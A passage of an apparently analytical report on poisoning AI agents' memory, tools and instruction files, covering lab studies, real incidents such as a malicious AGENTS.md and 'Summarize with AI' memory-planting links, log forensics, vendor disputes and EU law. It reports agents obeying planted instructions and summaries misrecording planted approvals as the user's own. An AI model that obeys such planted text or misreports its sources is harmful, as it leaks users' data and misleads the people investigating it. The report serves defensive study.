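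The order reversed when the researchers made the note look more current than the calendar. At the strongest setting, the smallest model followed the note 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time. The larger models could read the dates correctly, and they switched to the note as soon as its date was one day later than the calendar's. They appear to have applied a sensible rule, that newer information replaces older, without checking whether the newer source was reliable.

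This matters for poisoning because a planted memory is often newer than the fact it contradicts. But the test involved no attacker and no working memory system, and even the largest model was far smaller than those in commercial assistants. The smaller models also trusted an outdated document more than an outdated memory, so the weakness isn't specific to memory.

MemoryDojo suggests that resisting an injection when a model first reads it and resisting it in later sessions are separate abilities. The older GPT-5.4-mini obeyed the hostile text immediately in 48% to 72% of runs, depending on the memory system, compared with 4% to 26% for GPT-5.6-Luna. In later sessions, however, Luna was more vulnerable with four of the five memory systems. With Letta, Luna carried out the attacker's goal in 46% of later tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.4-mini. The comparison is biased against Luna because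 Yang and colleagues adapted the planted texts to it.

Newer commercial models also vary widely. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models without defences over 60 sessions of office work, with 150 false items planted for each model. The items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, 43% with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the difference came from which items the models saved. Haiku saved 6% of the planted items, but it also saved only three of eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents.

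Sonnet 5.5 acted on 42% of the false items that contradicted something the user had said, but on 86% of those that supplied a detail the user had never given.

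## Attempts and incidents outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, researchers supplied the hostile text themselves. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, and news reports often use the word "attack" whether researchers have shown only that a weakness exists, someone else has tried to exploit one with no known result, or, more rarely, harm has been confirmed.

In some cases someone plainly wrote text for a model to follow, but nobody has confirmed that any damage resulted. The clearest harm occurred in other incidents, and nobody has shown that an attacker deceived a model in those.

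| Case | What the attacker changed | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Postmark's MCP server, September 2025 | The server's code | Working theft of emails, with an unknown number of victims |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Engineers' devices; the part played by an AI tool is unclear | A theft of about $6.3 billion, but no manipulation of tool text or memory |
| "Summarize with AI" links, February 2026 | The assistant's memory | Attempts by 31 companies, with unknown effects on users |
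| Hostile skills on ClawdHub, February 2026 | Instructions that agents install | An attempt, with thousands of downloads |
| Instruction file in a Downloads folder, October 2026 | Instructions that agents load at the start | An attempt that an agent obeyed until security software stopped it |
| Instruction file altered by a code package | Instructions that agents load at the start | A weakness shown by researchers |

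### The copy of Postmark's server

Postmark is a service that sends emails for other companies' software. Its MCP server lets an agent send an email, list templates and look up delivery statistics. Postmark's owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing the server on GitHub when another developer copied the code and uploaded it under the same name to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm*. Postmark had not published its own server on npm.

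Fifteen versions of the copy worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. The security firm Koi found the change because its software flags packages that start behaving differently. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but the deletion did not protect people who had already installed it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious on 26 September.

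The added line was in the server's code, which runs only after the model has produced a tool call, so it did not deceive the model. When an agent asked the server to email a client, the server added the hidden recipient, sent the email and reported success. Koi's post explains that the assistant sees only a working email tool. It also blames assistants for copying emails to a stranger without question, which is misleading because the model never received an instruction to do so. A model that resisted every attack in MCPTox would have leaked the same emails, and so would an ordinary program that used the package.

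The case is a rug pull in the broad sense, since the developer changed the code after users had come to rely on it, but it isn't tool poisoning. According to Koi, nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so a host application comparing the new tool descriptions with the old would have found no difference.

The number of victims is much less certain than the mechanism. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth of them were in active use, which it treated as 300 organisations. It also guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Only the download figure is a measurement, and even that is doubtful, because Paubox, an email company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, only slightly more than one week's downloads at Koi's rate.

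Some of those downloads were probably of earlier, harmless versions, and one user or automated system can download a package many times. Postmark says the package stole users' emails, but neither Postmark nor Koi names a victim. Anyone who sent email through version 1.0.16 was exposed, but it is not known how many people did so or what the developer did with the emails.

### Binance's internal AI tool

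Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion in digital assets in a theft on 29 October 2026. In its *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, Binance gave the preliminary explanation that an attacker might have compromised an engineer's laptop, used it to reach an internal service and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. Binance had found no evidence that the private keys controlling its wallets had leaked.

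A fuller account followed on 3 November. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the attackers reached wallet engineers' devices using a tampered developer download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) adds that an engineer downloaded a malicious technical test during the fake recruitment. The attackers then moved between developers' devices until they reached a service that authorises wallet transactions.

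In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) also mentions a "tampered developer tool". The phrase refers to software that programmers use and doesn't imply that anyone altered a tool description for an agent.

The public evidence doesn't show tool manipulation or memory poisoning. Someone who controls an engineer's computer may be able to use an internal AI tool with that engineer's permissions. Because the attacker would appear to be authorised, they would not need a hostile tool description or a planted memory. Manipulation remains possible, since it isn't clear exactly how the attackers used the tool. Makhana Mornings adds that Binance's account is still subject to independent review and does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

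Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. That response fits an ordinary theft of access, but a company would probably do the same after an attack that also involved hostile text.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* cites a security expert who says Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack, exposing the risks of poorly secured workplace AI. But counting the $6.3 billion as a loss from prompt injection would be a mistake.

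### "Summarize with AI" links

The best documented attempts to write to the memory of people's assistants came from ordinary businesses. In February 2026, Microsoft described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons, which link to the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the summary request the visitor expects, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trustworthy source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations on the same subject.

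These links use the channel that Dash and colleagues call an explicit instruction. Unlike the hostile emails in their test cases, which reach the model as outside content, the text in these links arrives as the user's own message. Even a host application that carefully recorded where each memory came from would attribute the resulting memory to the user. That would be correct in a sense, because the user did click the button, but the button had offered only a summary.

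Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies' fields included finance, health and legal services, and one company sold security products. Some prompts were only instructions to treat a website as a source worth citing. The most aggressive were meant to store whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory, with product features and selling points.

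The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including an npm package and website plug-ins, whose makers promote them as a way to make a business better known to AI systems. Every case involved a real company, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. Microsoft compares the practice to adware and to the tricks websites use to rise in search results.

The study shows that companies tried this, but not how often it worked. Microsoft reports that the effect differed between assistants and changed over time. It also says that in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft did not count the people who clicked, the assistants that saved the text or the answers that changed as a result. Its examples of serious harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical.

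Success is plausible, since the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude saved false memories in the *Hidden in Memory* tests, although those memories came from documents rather than links. But the 50 prompts don't show how often an assistant saved a false memory or later acted on it.

Microsoft's evidence may also miss much of the practice. The researchers looked at links in email, so they wouldn't have seen a button on a website unless someone had also emailed its link. Their count of 50 distinct prompts also doesn't measure how many people clicked on each one, which could range from none to thousands. The data support the conclusion that dozens of companies in unrelated industries had adopted the technique by early 2026, which is narrower than Microsoft's belief that it is already widespread.

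Microsoft also raises a further risk, though it gives no case of it. Many of these websites have comments or forums, and an assistant that has learned to trust a site might also trust what strangers post there. A company's advertising could therefore make it easier for someone else to attack the assistant later.

By the time of the study, security organisations had catalogued memory poisoning. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, listed it in *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* in February 2025 and included memory and context poisoning in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, had an entry by February 2026, when Microsoft's post cited it. These listings give defenders a common name for the technique but do not show how often attackers use it.

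### Instruction files and skills

Coding agents have another kind of stored text. Developers put a file of standing instructions, such as how to run the tests, in a project's folder, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and several other agents use a file called AGENTS.md. Anthropic's Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md when CLAUDE.md is missing, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

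Such a file works much like persistent memory, except that a person is supposed to have written it. Google Cloud warns that the file can be dangerous even if it contains no attack code, because it influences which tools the agent uses, which files the agent trusts and what the agent does automatically. Developers also reuse these files across projects, which can spread hostile instructions.

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported that one of these files had redirected a coding agent on a customer's computer. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by the firm's researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, describes how the agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious. The firm's software stopped the installation before any code ran. The researchers traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file, written to look like ordinary engineering notes, in the customer's Downloads folder.

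In this incident, unlike the Postmark case, hostile text changed what an agent did outside a laboratory. The report also comes from a single company, which sells monitoring for agents. Nobody knows who put the file there, or how. Weizman and Samet showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything, but this is only a possible route.

The security engineer Marc David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file without asking by default, although they display a notification. Brave asked for approval. It's unclear how much damage the package would have done on this computer. According to David, the malware campaign behind it targets Windows, yet the planted file relied on a macOS feature.

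Forever then tested the file itself, and Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts, according to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026). Most of these attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. The attack also changed Codex's settings for the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again in later sessions, whichever folder the user opened. Deleting the file from Downloads would not reverse that change.

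For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file to obtain the user's login token. This worked in about half of the attempts. Weizman and Samet found Claude much harder to fool, but the two percentages are a poor measure of the difference because the text and the harmful action both differed.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing what its developers intended. According to Markovic, Codex follows these files only in folders it trusts, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. Developers could change this design so that the host application refuses to trust Downloads, or requires a person's approval before an agent changes its own settings. Claude Code normally asks for approval before making the change that Forever's file called for, which may partly explain why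 it was harder to attack.

The attack requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder, although Forever also tells executives that it works without anyone making a mistake. According to Weizman, whom Marc David quotes from BleepingComputer, people do this to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded.

Users can also install hostile instructions themselves. On 1 February 2026, the researcher Ido Levi found nine malicious skills on ClawdHub, a marketplace where agents find and install new abilities. Unlike the skills that HERMES writes for itself, all nine came from an outside publisher, and together they had about 6,880 downloads. The attack relied on agents following the instructions they had loaded and exploited no software flaw. A download doesn't show that an agent used the skill or carried out its instructions, so the count is a rough upper limit on installations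 and weak evidence of harm.

NVIDIA's security researchers found a weakness in Codex that is further from real use. They showed that a malicious code package can alter a project's AGENTS.md file to redirect the agent, and can also influence the agent's summary of its work. As NVIDIA acknowledges, the attacker can already run code in the project, so the attack adds less to their power than a file from a web page would. Like Invariant Labs' GitHub attack, this was a demonstration by researchers and not an attack by criminals.

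### How common the attacks are

Several of the available figures measure exposure but can easily be mistaken for measurements of attacks. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Both make attacks easier, but the firm describes only one customer whose agent had encountered a malicious file.

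The first of these figures is also hard to interpret. If a customer is a company, one employee who once started an agent in that folder could be enough for the company to be counted. The report's executive summary instead states that half of the companies had employees running these assistants, and doesn't mention the folder. Marc David could not check the numbers independently, and Cornelißen points out that the report is also advertising for Forever's product. A firm's customers are also unlikely to be typical of all companies.

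Some websites publish llms.txt files as guides for language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found references to unclaimed names in such files on 120 domains. An attacker could claim one of the names and wait for an agent to follow the outdated reference. According to TechRadar's headline, agents had installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. The weakness is serious, but the figure of 120 counts domains with these references, not attacks or victims.

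To estimate how common attacks are, researchers would have to examine a known number of agent sessions or stored memories and report how many contained hostile text. Microsoft came closest by searching real traffic over a fixed period, but without a total, such as the number of links examined, the 50 prompts can't be turned into a rate. Microsoft's June warning about poisoned tool descriptions included no count.

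Known cases probably under-represent memory poisoning because of how investigators find them. Koi noticed new behaviour in a package's code, and Forever's software recognised a package already on a list of malware. Both discoveries depended on signs that conventional security software can detect. A planted memory that makes an assistant favour one supplier involves no malicious package, and the user sees only a normal recommendation.

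Koi and Forever have a commercial interest in making their findings sound significant, because both sell products that they say would have stopped the attacks they reported. Koi called the Postmark copy the world's first sighting of a malicious MCP server in real use, and Forever described its own case as a kind of attack that the industry had not documented before. Their estimates of scale therefore call for more caution than their descriptions of what they found. Their commercial interest is no reason to doubt that the malicious code and the planted file existed, and OSV and Postmark separately confirm the malicious package.

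## Why it is hard to trace the cause and assign responsibility

Koi could point to one added line of code, and Forever Security could point to a file in a Downloads folder. The cause would be harder to find for the owner of the small firm whose agent forwards invoices to a stranger because of a false note in its memory. Several companies hold records of what happened, but probably none recorded how the stranger's email led the agent to forward the invoices.

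### The invoice example in the logs

Suppose the email arrived on 2 March, and on 9 April the agent sent a client's invoice to both the client and the stranger. The owner finds out a day later and looks for an explanation. Products differ in what they log and how long they keep it, but a fairly complete set of records might contain the following.

| Who keeps the record | 2 March | 9 April |
|---|---|---|
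| Mail tool | The agent opened the stranger's email, among others | The agent sent an invoice to the client and a copy to another address |
| Host application | The owner's request to go through the mail, the tool calls and their results | The owner's request for an invoice, the memory search and the calls to the mail tool |
| Memory store | A new entry about forwarding invoices, with its date | The same entry, returned by a search |
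| Model provider | The text the model received and produced | The text the model received, including the entry, and the tool calls it produced |

Every record is accurate, but none connects the memory entry to the stranger's email. The owner can use the entry's date to find the 2 March session, but the agent may have read thirty emails in that session. The host application could have saved the email's identifier with the entry, but many memory systems pass the whole session to the write function and keep only the result.

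The records also don't establish that the entry caused the forwarding. They show that the entry was in the context window before the model produced the call. The model might have forwarded the invoice for some other reason, such as an earlier invoice that had gone to the same address.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, gives an example of the same problem involving a web page. A log may show that an agent retrieved the page and later called an email tool, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. The survey therefore distinguishes what a step used from what it depended on. A host application can log everything it supplied to a step. But even with more detailed logs, someone has to rerun the step without a particular item, or track that item's influence while the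 agent runs, to find out whether the step depended on it.

The supplier of the mail tool could not reconstruct the case alone, because MCP's design keeps servers from reading the whole conversation. The model provider receives almost all the relevant text, but in separate requests five weeks apart, and it may have deleted the first request by the time anyone investigates.

### Obstacles to finding the cause

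Memory can put weeks between the hostile text and the harmful action, so an investigator can't trace the cause by reading a single log. In MemoryDojo, planted content still affected some agents more than 30 sessions after it arrived. By then the host application may use a newer model or different prompts, so a rerun would not reproduce the original conditions. The agent may also have saved records of its own harmful actions, which look like independent evidence that the owner wanted those actions.

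Summaries can make the record wrong as well as incomplete. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, five of nine coding agents usually recorded a planted approval as the user's own instruction. An investigator who relied on such a summary would conclude that the owner had asked for the forwarding.

If the owner asks the agent why it sent the copy, the answer may be unreliable. It comes from the same model, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge where text came from largely by how it sounds. Wang and colleagues' survey treats an agent's account of its sources as the weakest kind of evidence, since a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. A vague answer also makes the problem harder to correct. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a user can't fix an outdated preference if the agent presents the resulting behaviour as a general tendency of the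 model.

A manipulated tool description can change an agent's behavior without appearing in the log of its tool calls. In Invariant Labs' shadowing experiment, the agent called only the trusted email tool, so the log would contain nothing from the malicious server. An investigator would need the exact text of every tool description that was in the context window at the time, and the server may have changed its description since then.

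Systems with several agents have more steps at which the cause of a failure can be obscured. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes how one agent's error can spread to the others, making its origin hard to find. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has no single correct explanation, and criticises an earlier benchmark, Who&When, for labelling one decisive step in each failed run.

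The invoice case supports this argument even though it involves only one agent. The stranger wrote a false statement, the write function saved it, the search returned it, the model acted on it, and the host application sent an invoice to a new address without requiring confirmation. A change at any of these points would have prevented the loss. Even if the owner established every fact, they would still have to decide which failure to call the cause.

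### The Misattribution Gap

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) expect organisations to blame the model and retrain it when an agent breaks a rule, even when the real cause is a poisoned memory entry. Retraining leaves that entry in place, so the agent breaks the rule again.

In their experiment, three agents wrote a report together. One retrieved company policies, another summarised them, and the third wrote the final text. They shared one document store, which held 90 genuine background documents and received the agents' outputs after each session. The attacker could only upload a document, which resembled an ordinary compliance policy but led the agents to include customer, account or patient identifiers that privacy rules barred from these reports.

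The researchers tested 70 such documents, 50 for finance and 20 for health records. They excluded five because the main model, gpt-oss-20b, included the identifier even without the planted document. For the other 65, they measured the effect as a difference:

effect = (violation rate with the document) − (violation rate without it)

The average effect across the five models was 60 percentage points. It was 69 with gpt-oss-20b and 51 with Mistral-7B, the least affected model. A longer test used 14 of the most effective documents and four models. By the fifth session, 64% of the document-model pairs had reached a violation rate of 100%, and the average effect on safety was about the same after 20 sessions as after five.

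It is less certain how often the agents disclosed identifiers. A literal text search found the prohibited field in 19.5% of outputs, and adding a language-model judge raised the figure to 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without naming it. Even if they are right, most of the reported harm depends on how the judge interpreted the outputs.

The researchers tested whether investigators could find the cause by applying three methods from Who&When to 64 cases of confirmed harm. In every case, the cause was the planted document.

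| Method | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Called the cause ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Narrow the log down by halves | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Read the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

Only one of the three methods confidently blamed the model in all 64 failures, although the paper's abstract states that "the attribution system" did. Ahad and colleagues argue that an organisation would also retrain the model after an ambiguous result, but they did not study what organisations do with such results.

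They report a p-value of 5.21 × 10⁻²² for the method that was always wrong. This is the probability that a method with 53.5% accuracy would fail 64 times in a row:

(1 − 0.535)⁶⁴ ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻²²

The 53.5% comes from Who&When's tests on ordinary failures, where the task was to name the responsible agent rather than to choose between memory and model. The tiny probability therefore shows that the method did far worse here than on the task it was built for. It does not show that the cause is impossible to find from the logs.

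### Does the argument hold?

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that any series of session logs from a system with poisoned memory could have come from a misaligned model with clean memory. Auditors of the model could then never tell the two cases apart. In the proof, they replace the planted document with harmless filler and adjust the model so that it breaks the rule equally often.

The theorem covers only audits that ignore what the model read, although the paper's own definition of a session log includes the text the agents retrieved. Someone who read the logs would see a policy about identifiers in one case and filler in the other. Ahad and colleagues reply that the policy looks legitimate, so nothing in the log marks it as hostile. An investigator might accept the policy as real but would still see that the agent had followed a document.

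Even an audit of the model alone could separate the two cases if it included a test with clean memory. A misaligned model would still include the identifiers, while a sound model would usually stop. The researchers applied this principle in their own method, which removes documents one at a time and reruns the agents. It identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. In the three attack cases it missed, gpt-oss-20b kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, apparently because earlier outputs in memory already contained similar language.

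In 59 of the 65 valid cases, gpt-oss-20b cited the planted document in its reasoning as the authority for including the identifier. In the other six, it followed the document without citing it. The safety filters didn't scan the reasoning. An investigator with access to it could have found the citations, but many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning.

The claim that operators may retrain a model when they need to quarantine a memory has the least support. Ahad and colleagues describe an imaginary company that keeps retraining its model while the violation keeps returning, but they retrained no model themselves. They also write that field data documents "31 organizations in this loop", but these are the 31 companies that Microsoft found trying to plant recommendations in people's assistants, not victims that had retrained a model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*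 repeats the claim, but it relies on a study with the same design and isn't separate evidence.

Automated tools that analyse an agent's log can attribute a failure to the wrong component, and an organisation that examines only the model could miss a poisoned memory. Rerunning the task with the memory removed takes much less work than retraining the model, so it makes sense to try that first.

### What a sufficient record would contain

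Wang and colleagues' survey lists the information that a memory system should keep so that others can check it later. For the invoice case, it would include:

- **When the agent writes an entry:** the source (here, the stranger's email), the time, the program or agent that wrote it, the evidence for it and the system's confidence in it.
- **When the entry changes:** the previous version, the source of the change, the reason for it and any conflict with other entries.
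- **When a search returns it:** the query, the entries returned, their ranking and the tool call or answer that used them.
- **When someone deletes it:** the reason, and the later actions and entries that it affected.

With a record of later effects, the owner could find every forwarded invoice and every later entry that treated the forwarding as normal.

The survey also recommends saving checkpoints so that an investigator can rerun part of a session. It advises developers to fund this and agreed procedures for human judgement before they fund logging every token. Without a rerun, a log can support an account of what happened, but not the claim that a particular memory caused a particular action.

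Systems also need to record what caused an agent's action separately from what justified it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a true, relevant document may have had no effect. If a system records only that an entry was in the context window, an investigator can't tell whether the entry influenced the action.

None of the seven memory systems that the survey rated keeps a complete record. All seven have at least some support for documenting what they write and retrieve, but they do much less to handle conflicts, find outdated entries or check entries against evidence. The ratings for four of them illustrate this:

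| Memory system | Handles conflicts | Finds outdated entries | Checks entries against evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | No | No | No |
| MemGPT | No, but exposes the information needed | No, but exposes the information needed | No |
| A-MEM | No, but exposes the information needed | Partly | No |
| Mem0 | No, but exposes the information needed | Partly | Partly |

A few security tools do better by tracking influence from outside the memory system, but the results do not persist beyond the session. The survey's ratings were made jointly, without an independent second rater, and the table doesn't include HERMES or OpenClaw.

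A complete record would also need protection against later changes. None of the tracing systems the survey compared is reported to sign its records or make alterations detectable. This matters little to a developer looking for a bug in their own agent, but much more in a dispute, where the company that runs the agent may hold the only log and have a reason to edit it. Full records are also risky to keep, because they would contain clients' data, private documents and sometimes passwords.

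### Three disputes between researchers and vendors

Even when the record of events is perfect, people can disagree about who should have prevented the harm. Security researchers and vendors have publicly disagreed about this at least three times since October 2025.

Unit 42 showed that a web page could plant instructions in the session summaries of an agent built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. It attributed this to prompt injection, a weakness of language models in general, and not to a vulnerability in Amazon's platform. Amazon considered the risk easy to reduce by turning on its Guardrails filter.

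Amazon's best argument is that it already offered a protection, Guardrails, which the researchers had left off, and that no cloud provider can remove a weakness shared by all language models. But the attack also relied on Amazon's own summary template and its decision to put summaries in the system prompt, both of which customers got by default. The demonstration doesn't show whether Guardrails would have stopped the attack.

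Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is another Amazon service for running agents. Its starter toolkit sets up an agent and automatically creates its permissions. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that the default permissions let an agent read or change the memory of every other agent in the same customer account if it knew that memory's identifier. Other default permissions let the researchers find the identifier.

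AWS told Unit 42 that these permissions "should never be used in a production system". On this view, the toolkit is for trying things out, and a customer who runs a real service has to set narrower permissions. This division of work is normal in cloud computing, and AWS's documentation now warns customers about it.

The timing supports Unit 42's position, however, because AWS added the warning only after Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025. Before the warning, a developer could reasonably have assumed that permissions created by Amazon's own tool were safe to use. AWS also had more control here than in the earlier case, because it could narrow a default permission without solving prompt injection. The broad permissions also make the cause harder to trace, because any agent in the account could have written a false memory, and investigators have to look beyond the agent that acted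 on it.

In April 2026, the security firm OX Security criticised the way the Model Context Protocol (MCP) starts servers on a user's own computer. The host application runs a command to start the server, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (STDIO). An outsider who can influence the command can run software of their choice. The attacker doesn't have to deceive a model, so this isn't tool poisoning, but it raises the same question of who should prevent misuse.

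OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* estimates that the design exposes up to 200,000 servers and software with more than 150 million downloads. These figures measure possible exposure, not attacks. OX says it repeatedly recommended that Anthropic make changes, but Anthropic declined to alter the protocol.

According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic's only on-the-record word is "expected". OX's account attributes a fuller position to Anthropic, that the design is a secure default and that developers must check what they pass to it. The best technical argument for Anthropic's side comes from VentureBeat, which says that the connection is meant to start a program, so filtering the command would either break the connection or move the danger to another layer.

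OX's best argument is about scale. A change in the shared code would protect every project built on it, whereas Anthropic's approach requires a very large number of developers to get the same check right. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists the four changes that OX proposed:

1. Replace free-form commands with a declared list of what a server may run.
2. Block high-risk programs by default.
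3. Require developers to turn on a "dangerous mode" before a command can include changing inputs.
4. Require marketplaces to verify developers and the security information they sign.

The objection that filtering would break the connection applies best to the first two proposals. It is weaker against the third, which would leave the feature available to developers who chose it, although existing projects would need updating. The fourth concerns marketplaces and would not change how the connection works.

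Later changes to MCP have continued to rely on developers for security. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports the internet company Akamai's view that the July 2026 version removes some older risks and strengthens authentication, but gives developers and platform operators more responsibility. For example, client software now holds information about a task's state, which an attacker might alter. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) likewise argues that the new version moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run.

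*MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OX later examined more than 15,000 MCP servers and found security shortcomings. This supports OX's earlier doubts that developers can carry this responsibility, but the evidence comes from OX itself.

In each dispute, the vendor left the remaining work to its customers or to developers. That is most reasonable when they know about the risk and can act on it. The customer in the first case could turn on a filter, and AWS's customers can now read a warning. The owner of the small firm is in a much weaker position, because someone who buys a finished assistant can't inspect its memory template, its permissions or the commands that start its tools.

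### How the law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to the companies in this chain. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

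The Act requires more for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) must design it to log events automatically and resist attempts to manipulate it. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A company that supplies a tool for such a system must agree in writing to give the provider the information the provider needs, but the Act exempts most free and open-source tools.

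These rules would do little to help the small firm. An agent that sends invoices is probably not a high-risk system, and the Act doesn't require logs to show where a memory came from. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also report severe security incidents. Most of the other duties, including secure default settings, start on 11 December 2027. Stand-alone cloud services generally fall outside the Act, so it may not cover a service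 such as Bedrock.

Because of the reporting duty, whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability has legal consequences. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a manufacturer can't avoid the duty just by calling the behaviour expected. However, the duty to report exploitation applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the weakness. A researcher's demonstration on their own system isn't such evidence, and an attack that nobody can trace may never produce any.

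The revised Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that a defective product caused the damage. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability just because an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

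These presumptions could help people who can't reconstruct what an agent did, but they would not help the firm recover its loss. Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a company's purely financial losses, or property and data used only for work. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made some claims based on fault easier to prove.

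If the invoices contained personal data, EU data-protection law generally requires the firm itself to notify the authority within 72 hours of learning about the leak, even if it hasn't yet found the cause. The exception is a leak that is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Courts have so far said more about who is responsible for an AI system's actions than about systems that outsiders have manipulated. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information about fares that its chatbot had given a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a supplier of screening software, on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. Amazon's lawsuit against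 Perplexity, filed in November 2025, concerns whether a shopping agent may access Amazon's site with a user's permission but without Amazon's. None of these cases was about an outsider poisoning an agent's memory or tools.

Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. A company whose agent acted on a planted memory could therefore blame the attacker or a supplier, but it would need evidence of where the memory came from.

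The small firm would be in a similar position. A client whose confidential invoice went to a stranger would probably complain to the firm, which chose the agent and gave it access to the mailbox. To recover its own loss from a supplier, the firm would usually have to rely on its contract or prove negligence. If the contract doesn't settle the matter, the firm would have to show which component failed, using logs that don't connect the email to the memory.

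## Scanning, pinning and content filters

Finding the cause of a loss is slow and often inconclusive, so the first defences against tool manipulation tried to expose hostile text before an agent acted on it. When Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning in April 2025, it proposed that host applications show users full tool descriptions and pin approved ones. Ten days later it released a scanner for hidden instructions.

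### Showing the full description

Invariant Labs suggested using colours or other visual cues to mark the parts of a tool's description that are normally visible only to the model. In the Cursor experiment, this would have shown the user that the description of an addition tool included a request for private files.

This defence depends on someone reading the text. A user with five servers may have dozens of descriptions to check, many of them technical, and a hostile instruction can look like ordinary documentation. Checking a server's popularity is a poor substitute for reading its descriptions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the code of 14,353 servers listed in MCP's official registry and found practically no correlation between a project's stars on GitHub and the number of security weaknesses that a scanner found in it.

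### What MCP-Scan checks

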